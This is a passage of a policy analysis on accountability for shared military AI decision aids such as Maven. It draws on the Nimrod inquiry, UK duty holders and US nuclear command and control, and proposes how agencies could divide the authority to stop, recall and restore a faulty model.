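The RAF flew the Nimrods, but a project team in the Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported all three services, was responsible for keeping them airworthy. The team had paid the manufacturer to produce the safety case, a document meant to show why an aircraft is safe to fly, but the safety case did not include the danger.

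*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, shows that a named person, the leader of the project team, was responsible for the Nimrod's airworthiness under delegated authority before the crash. But the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes how the logistics organisation was under orders to cut its costs by 20% in about five years, while the RAF was flying its old Nimrods more often and for longer than planned. The leader's job, which a colleague called "awesome", left him little time for the safety case. He felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the tier of two-star officers above him from the airworthiness chain.

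In 1998 an RAF team warned about the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrods. The team's concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that year as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

Haddon-Cave blamed the project leader and a colleague by name for the poor safety case, and said the pressure on them explained but did not excuse their failures. He also blamed a general and an air chief marshal, both former heads of the logistics organisation, for the cuts and constant reorganisation. A less thorough inquiry might have blamed only the project team and made its leader the scapegoat.

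In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) said the organisation had become so complex that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. He criticised management by committee and the way power over budgets had moved away from the people with the most direct working knowledge. He also said it is easy to blame "the guy with the screwdriver".

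The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. It created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), and appointed "duty holders" at three levels. The head of each service is a senior duty holder. Below them, two-star officers are responsible for particular aircraft, and the duty holders at the lowest level are usually station commanders.

The Ministry of Defence regulation *RA 1020* makes each duty holder personally and legally accountable for risks to life. If a duty holder can't show that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, routine flying must stop. Each duty holder has expert advisers, including a chief air engineer, and the regulator must approve duty-holder appointments below the service chiefs. Under the regulation, officers responsible for particular aircraft should also have "all the levers necessary" to manage the risk.

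Duty holders don't control the whole budget. A duty holder who considers a proposed saving dangerous records an objection, which stays in the planning documents until the duty holder withdraws it. A named official of at least two-star rank must take responsibility for overruling it. Even then, the duty holder doesn't have to accept the risk, and could presumably stop the flights instead. The project leader of 2006 would have had a much stronger position with this right.

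Duty holders exercise these powers outside the ordinary chain of command. They answer to the Secretary of State through a separate chain, and other commanders must not direct or try to influence their safety decisions. The MOD describes the resulting tension between safety and operations as beneficial. Britain deliberately separated accountability from command after people died, which counts against the argument that one should simply follow the other.

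In a war, an operational commander can still order a flight outside the limits the duty holder has set for operating an aircraft safely, such as its approved equipment and its crew's training. Responsibility for the extra risk then moves to the commander, who must be ready to justify the order afterwards. Under the regulation, 72 hours is the longest reasonable time to keep operating outside the limits in all but the most exceptional cases. By then, the duty holder should have widened the limits, or the activity should end. If the commander and duty holder still disagree, they can take the dispute up to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Britain's most senior officer.

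When services share aircraft, a duty holder in a joint organisation may answer to more than one service chief, which again splits accountability near the top.

The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, an early outside review of the reforms, found that the ministry had filled the duty holder posts and that the holders understood the regulator's role. However, the regulator had never reached its planned number of staff and still needed to clarify how responsibilities were divided between duty holders and the organisations that support them. The ministry had left each service to decide when an aircraft type could enter use, although Haddon-Cave wanted the new regulator to have a larger role in that decision. Because these findings concern posts and procedures, they don't show how many crashes the duty holders have prevented, and fatal crashes of large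 military aircraft are probably too rare for accident figures to show it either.

### Nuclear command and control

Many organisations share the American nuclear command and control network, as they do Maven. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the network has 250 systems on the ground, in aircraft and in space, spread across the services, combatant commands and other parts of the Pentagon. These systems warn of a missile attack, let the President confer with advisers and carry orders to bombers, submarines and missile silos. GAO reports that a 2015 Pentagon review made recommendations to address "diffused responsibility, accountability, and authority" for the network.

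In 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the country's nuclear forces, the single operational commander for the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM’s New NC3 Center Suggests Program Changes* describes STRATCOM's commander as the chief authority for managing the network, integrating its parts and setting its requirements. A new STRATCOM centre passes information and proposals between Pentagon leaders and the services. In 2019, the centre was still working out its organisation, processes and funding.

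The commander can therefore say what the network must do, but the services still run most of the programmes that build it. The Space Force is replacing the early-warning satellites, the Air Force is buying the President's new airborne command centre, and the Navy is upgrading the aircraft that relay orders to submarines. If one of these programmes is late, the commander can press the service concerned but can't simply pay for it out of STRATCOM's own budget.

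The Congressional Budget Office estimated that maintaining and modernising the network would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. In 2018, members of Congress said they expected "clear improvements in lines of authority and decision-making". In 2023, Congress created a single budget category for the network and required a yearly assessment of its funding, including priorities, significant changes and risks (U.S. Code, 2023). That should make it easier to notice if one service neglects its share, although whoever notices may not be able to change the budget.

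Auditors have continued to find problems since 2018. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2020) found progress on earlier recommendations, but it also found that nuclear systems were hard to sustain and that the Pentagon needed to monitor its improvements more effectively. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon clarify who is responsible for overseeing nuclear command and control. These findings suggest that naming one lead didn't settle everyone else's role, but they don't establish that the commander's limited power over the services' budgets caused the problems.

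GAO addressed budget power more directly in February 2026, when it recommended giving the office of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, more authority over the services' spending on new technology. That office also oversees Maven. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the services objected, saying this would cause delays and restrict their autonomy. The office estimates that it knows of only 70% to 80% of what the services are developing in fields such as AI, which would make it hard for the office to answer for all of that work.

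STRATCOM's position also differs from that of anyone who might run Maven. Nuclear command and control has to work at all times, even during an attack, so a system-wide stop would itself be a disaster. The nuclear network protects against false alarms by requiring data from two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. Two commands that receive the same detection from Maven don't have that protection.

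### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also planning a single command for drones and other unmanned forces. GAO had urged it to name one accountable entity for unmanned aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth proposed a four-star combatant command called Autonomous Warfare Command and set up a team, Project Agincourt, to prepare it.

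Under a memo of 30 November obtained by Vincent, the command should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon is to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January. The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, working with industry and the rest of the armed forces.

Hegseth wants the command to have some of the powers of a military service, which most combatant commands lack. The proposal is modeled on US Special Operations Command, which already has its own budget and buys its own equipment. National Law Review says that the President can set up a combatant command under existing law but that these extra powers may need legislation. The Senate must also confirm the commander. Vincent, however, reports that creating the command itself requires Congress to act. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass a law, the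 Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

For now, the Project Agincourt team can recommend how to divide money among the services and can test a new way of buying equipment, but the services still control most of the funding and purchasing. That leaves the team, like STRATCOM, with wide responsibility and limited control over other organizations' budgets.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has a rival version in section 917 of its draft defence act. It would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, component commands from the services, dedicated careers and the authority to run operational tests. This command would have less power to buy equipment than the one in Hegseth's version. The House has no equivalent provision.

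Neither version settles who controls a shared decision aid. Both concern unmanned forces, and neither would transfer Maven to the new command. The new command's leader could stop its own drones from acting on Maven's recommendations, but Central Command could still use those recommendations to choose targets for crewed aircraft. At most, the new command would show whether Congress is willing to give one officer enough money to carry out a responsibility that spans the services.

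### What separated the stronger roles from the weaker ones

The table compares the four roles on the points that seem to have mattered most.

| Role | Power to stop operations | Access to technical information | Control of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air component commander | Can change or cancel missions | Good on current flights; relies on the services for faults in equipment | Little; the services buy aircraft and train crews |
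| Provide Comfort task force commander | Strong on paper, but the officer on the AWACS didn't use it | The AWACS crew's knowledge didn't reach the pilots | Little; he couldn't obtain even one F-15 adviser |
| British duty holder | Must stop routine flying if a risk is unacceptable | Own engineers and advisers, plus audits by the regulator | Partial; can object formally and make somebody own the refusal |
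| STRATCOM's commander for the nuclear network | Of little use, because the network must keep running | A dedicated centre, which relies on the services for information | Limited; sets requirements but doesn't hold most of the budgets |

A power to stop seems to work only if people expect its holder to use it. Operation Provide Comfort had the right rule, but a former commander misdescribed it and pilots disputed it. The duty holder's power is harder to overlook because it comes with personal legal liability and a duty to act.

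Technical information matters just as much, because an officer can't stop a failure they don't know about. Better information would probably have saved the Black Hawks even with the same chain of command. For Maven, an accountable officer would need to see NGA's test results and reports of false detections from every command, including those reluctant to send them.

Money seems to matter most for faults that develop slowly. It would have made little difference in the last minutes before the Black Hawk shootdown, but in the Nimrod case, years of cuts had weakened the airworthiness system. Full control of the budget may not be necessary, though. The British rule that someone must put their name to any decision to overrule a safety objection costs very little and would be simple to copy for Maven.

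These few cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't prove a general rule. Inquiries follow disasters, so there is much more evidence about single roles that failed than about ones that worked. The military also made many changes at once after each accident, so nobody can say whether the full-time air commander or the new radios did more to protect later helicopter flights. None of these cases involved a model whose errors could change suddenly with a software update.

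These cases support the bottleneck objection less than they support the other two objections. None of the stronger roles required one person to make every decision. Horner didn't approve each shot, duty holders work at three levels, and a British commander in combat can exceed the safety limits first and explain later. An officer answerable for Maven would have to delegate similarly. Maven's program director, a colonel in Washington, couldn't personally judge every request to switch off a function during a war, and the commands making those requests often couldn't wait.

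## How could stopping authority be divided among agencies?

Agencies that share a system like Maven would probably do best to let each agency stop its own use immediately, let every user report faults, and have one official decide whether to stop the system for everyone. The obvious alternatives tend to either leave a bad model running or stop a good one too often. Little direct evidence exists, so this recommendation rests mostly on simple arithmetic and on how agencies handle similar problems, such as stopping drones near civilian aircraft.

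### Four possible arrangements

| Arrangement | Who restarts the system | If the decider can't be reached | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official decides for all | The same official | Everyone keeps using the faulty system unless a deputy can act | Agencies must wait, even to protect their own forces |
| Any agency may stop the whole system | The agency that stopped it, or a neutral official | Another agency can order the stop, but the system may stay off if nobody can find whoever ordered it | One cautious agency can take the system away from all the others |
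| A majority must agree | A second majority | Each missing voter in effect votes to carry on | Voting is slow, and most voters may know nothing about the fault |
| Each agency may make a local stop, and one official decides on a system-wide stop | Each agency for its own use, and the official for the whole system | Agencies can still protect their own forces, but other users keep the fault | A local stop can disrupt other agencies' work |

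Deciding who may restart the system is especially difficult when any agency may stop it. If only the agency that stopped it may restart it, a headquarters that hardly uses Maven can keep it from a command under attack. If any agency may restart it, two agencies that disagree can repeatedly switch it off and on. A majority vote avoids this, but it gives a command planning fuel deliveries the same say as one defending a base.

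In November, the US departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement that resembles the mixed arrangement in the last row (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). Jamming a drone can also disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, will assess proposed counter-drone systems and share any data that show unsafe conditions. If the FAA wants more protection, it can take its own measures, including restricting airspace to keep airliners away from a jammer without having to switch the jammer off. The departments did not publish the agreement's text, so it is unclear who makes the final decision if the Defense Department objects.

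### When is stopping worth the cost?

The numbers in this example, and in the ones about 11 users below, are illustrative.

Let p be the probability that a suspected fault is real, L the loss from continuing to use the aid if it is, and S the loss an agency bears from stopping, whether or not the fault is real. The average loss from continuing is p × L, so an agency should stop when p × L is greater than S, or equivalently when p is greater than S/L.

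Suppose the probability of a real fault, p, is 0.10. A supply headquarters would lose 100, on its own scale, by continuing to use a faulty aid and 2 by stopping it. Its ratio of these losses, S/L, is 0.02, which is below p, so it should stop. A command under missile attack would also lose 100 from a real fault, but it would lose 50 by stopping because it would no longer have its best view of the battle. Its S/L is 0.50, which is above p, so it should keep using the aid. The two headquarters can therefore correctly make different decisions from the same evidence.

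The expected loss is 20 if both agencies keep using the system, 52 if an official stops it for both, and 12 if only the supply headquarters stops using it. Local stops are useful because they can reduce the total loss in cases like this one.

But a command may leave out losses to others. If the attacked command's false targets would also cause losses of 500 to allies and civilians, the true L is 600 and S/L falls to about 0.08, so the command should stop after all. An official who answers for the whole force is more likely to count those losses, which is the best reason to let that official overrule a command that wants to carry on.

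The formula also assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If copies already circulating would cause half the damage, stopping prevents only the other half, and p has to be twice as high to justify it.

### Eleven users watching one system

Suppose there are 11 users, about as many as there are US combatant commands. Each has a 30% chance of noticing a real fault and a 1% chance each day of raising a false alarm, independently of the others.

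The chance that all 11 miss a real fault is 0.7¹¹, or about 2%, so if any user can stop the system, they will catch about 98% of faults. The chance that nobody raises a false alarm on a given day is 0.99¹¹, or about 89.5%, so a sound system will stop on about 10.5% of days. A similar calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Who must raise the alarm | Real faults caught | Days on which a sound system stops |
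|---|---|---|
| One designated watcher | 30% | 1% |
| Any one of the 11 | 98% | 10.5% |
| Any two of the 11 | 89% | 0.5% |
| A majority, meaning six of the 11 | 8% | Almost none |

A majority rule would miss most faults because most users don't notice them. Letting any single user stop the system would catch nearly every fault, but it would also shut down a working Maven about every ten days, and commands would soon look for ways around the rule.

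Letting any user raise an alarm is much less disruptive if the alarm only starts an investigation. If one official then confirmed 90% of the real faults that users reported and dismissed 90% of the false alarms, the users and the official together would catch about 88% of real faults and stop a sound system on about 1% of days. The official also knows, or can ask, how a stop would affect each command, which a count of alarms doesn't show.

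In theory, requiring any two users to agree to a stop works about as well as having one official decide. It would be a sensible backup for when nobody can reach the official.

The official can learn a lot by asking the other users to check for the fault. Suppose a real fault is present on one day in 100, and any user who notices it does so that day. One user's report alone raises the chance of a real fault from 1% to about 23%. If the other ten users check and find nothing, the chance drops back below 1%. If only one of the ten confirms the fault, the chance is about 29%, and if two do, it is about 94%. The supply headquarters should stop using the aid at the first report and resume if nobody confirms the fault, while the command under attack should keep using it until a third user reports the fault.

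### Why shared data spoils the calculation

Maven's users aren't independent of one another, because they share data and models and may have had the same training. One risk of decision aids that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list is that people spend less time cross-checking information, which would make users' judgements even more alike.

Suppose half of all real faults leave a visible clue, which each user has a 60% chance of spotting. The other half look completely normal on the shared map, so nobody spots them. Each user still notices 30% of faults overall. But all 11 together now catch only 50%, and another 11 users would add almost nothing. (A majority rule improves to about 38%, because most users spot a fault that leaves a clue.)

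One watcher with a separate source of information would help far more than extra people looking at the same screen. If that watcher compared Maven's detections with images from outside the system and had a 30% chance of noticing any given fault, the share of faults caught would rise from 50% to 65%. The agencies should therefore pay for this outside check before adding more people.

When ten headquarters rely on shared data, their silence or agreement may mean very little. Somebody has to ask each one what it compared the detection with. One person can do this fairly easily by phone, but it is hard to do by vote, so shared data strengthens the case for a single decider.

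Nobody outside the Pentagon knows the real detection rates. The Pentagon could estimate them by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many headquarters report each one.

### What an agreement would contain

An agreement between agencies can't create powers that its signatories lack. For Maven, the Secretary of Defense has authority over both the commands and the software, and would have to delegate the authority to stop the whole system to a particular post. The agencies could then agree on how to use it.

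Suppose an analyst in Hawaii finds at two in the morning that the latest image model has marked three fishing sheds as missile launchers. The analyst rejects the detections and reports them. An officer on duty must then be able to reach the official or, if the official is unavailable, a named deputy. At least one deputy should work in a different place and on a different network, since a single failure might cut off everyone in one building. *Transforming in Contact* (Samuel, 2026), an article on sharing AI across government, proposes similar fallback authorities for when communications fail.

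The agreement should also set time limits. For example, if nobody with authority answers within 15 minutes, the program office could put a warning on every user's screen. If two agencies had also found the fault using different sources, the office could withdraw the model for four hours. The responsible official would then have to renew or end the stop in writing. If that official was still out of reach, the suspect model should stay off, but any command that urgently needed it could ask the next deputy to restore access for that command alone.

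The triggers are harder to write. They might include an error rate above the one testers accepted, a repeated mistake that two sources confirm, or any false output that contributed to an attack on civilians or friendly forces. Each agency should estimate its own S and L in advance, because nobody will do it well during an attack. Samuel proposes that agencies set thresholds for "suspension or rollback" before they introduce a new capability, and sort uses into green, amber and red by risk. This is a sensible start, but Samuel doesn't suggest any thresholds.

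Once somebody stops the model, every user needs to know what was wrong, when the problem began, and which outputs it affected. The notice has to reach users outside Maven, because other tools also use NGA's models. Samuel's proposed central registry would help because it would record models, their versions and their authorised uses. If it also listed the tools that contain each model, the program office could find all the affected tools in minutes.

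Recalling outputs takes longer than sending a notice because the detections of the fishing sheds may already be in an ally's database or an air planner's spreadsheet. Each agency that passed the detections on should have to contact the recipients and get a reply, starting with anyone who might attack one of the sheds in the next few hours. A recall message that nobody acknowledges should count as a failed recall.

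The commands also need a fallback that they have tried recently, such as the previous version of the model or a small team that can check images by hand. They could practise by working one shift without the model every few months. This takes up staff time that Maven was supposed to save, but it lowers S, which makes it easier to stop for a real fault.

Before restarting the model, the official should know what caused the fault, or have switched off the part that contains it. Someone other than the developer should test the repair on the cases that failed. The model could then return to one headquarters first, with a notice to the others about what has changed. Detections the model made while faulty should stay withdrawn until a person has checked them.

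Engineers will want to fix the fault quickly and could destroy evidence in the process. The agreement should require that, before they change anything, they save the records investigators would need. Samuel wants contracts that give investigators access to suppliers' material. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also keep readable traces of an AI system's reasoning. Samuel suggests timing how long agencies take to produce a full audit trail, and they could easily measure this in an exercise.

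### Responsible-AI officers in units

Each headquarters needs someone to receive these reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) that military units appoint responsible-AI officers, modelled on the safety officers who already record accidents and near misses. The responsible-AI officers would teach colleagues about AI, document system flaws and users' mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority.

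A trained officer might notice more than 30% of faults, and could ask whether a colleague's suspicion came from an outside source before passing it on. But the officer's job, as CSET describes it, is to report and reduce risks, and doesn't include the power to stop the system. The commander could authorize the officer to stop it locally. The power to stop it across all commands should stay with someone who can see reports from every command.

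Britain has Responsible AI Senior Officers in 17 defence organisations. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", so they would not be the right people to contact about the fishing sheds. The ministry also calls working-level officers who can take problems to the senior ones "a model for success". Its endorsement is weak evidence, because it gives no figures on incidents caught and describes the officers' duties largely in CSET's words.

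The Pentagon would probably struggle to staff such posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's central responsible-AI team had filled only three of its ten positions by February. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised. If the Pentagon made unit-level officers part-time, they might do little more than forward emails. Leaders can also let such posts disappear when their priorities change, as happened with the civilian-harm specialists.

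### Councils that advise and councils that decide

Samuel also proposes several bodies to link agencies, including a standards board for autonomous systems and an ethics board that could give quick advice in a crisis. Samuel would pilot the framework first, but has no results yet.

The Pentagon already has one such body, the Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that during the gap they had problems that more collaboration might have helped with. The council still has no charter. GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that the Pentagon define the council's roles and decide how often it should meet.

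A charter would also have to say whether the council gives orders or advice. In a 2022 FedScoop article, *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*, former Pentagon AI official Greg Allen raised this question about a more senior body, the department's AI governing council. A deputy head of the office that ran the governing council replied only that the office was ready to make whatever decisions the Deputy Secretary delegated to it.

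Even a well-run council would meet too rarely to handle a false target, but it could agree on what should trigger a stop, compare the agencies' estimates of L and S, and review each stop afterwards. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times. A council won't fix that unless it names someone to order stops between meetings.

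### The counter-drone memo as a model

Hegseth's memo of September 2026 does at least require names. It was a response to confusion over who could approve defences against drones at military bases. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon's policy office and the services kept different lists of the sites that qualified for protection. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the inspector general also found that the levels of approval varied "drastically by service" and that officials in the same service interpreted the policies differently.

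The memo requires every approval hurdle to have a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes, according to ExecutiveGov. Officials may also grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. A joint task force will collect technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures in one place, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

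The Pentagon could adapt most of this for stopping a decision aid. Each shared model would have a named owner, who would have to answer a request to withdraw it within minutes or hours instead of 30 days. An owner who refused would sign an explanation. If the owner didn't answer, the decision would pass to the next person on the list, which is stronger than the counter-drone memo's provision that only sends the requester to the Secretary's office.

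But the memo was meant to speed up approvals. Vincent reports that the corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". An official who had to record only the harm from refusing would have a reason to approve a doubtful system. The owner of a decision aid should therefore record estimates of the expected harm both from keeping it running (L) and from stopping it (S).

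The correction also shows how quickly a contact list can go out of date. In September, under the memo, completed legal reviews went to a deputy general counsel. Less than six weeks later, Hegseth removed that post from the memo and had the reviews go through the task force's legal adviser instead. Agencies that depend on a named official to stop a faulty model should call that official's number regularly, including at night, to check that the right person still answers.
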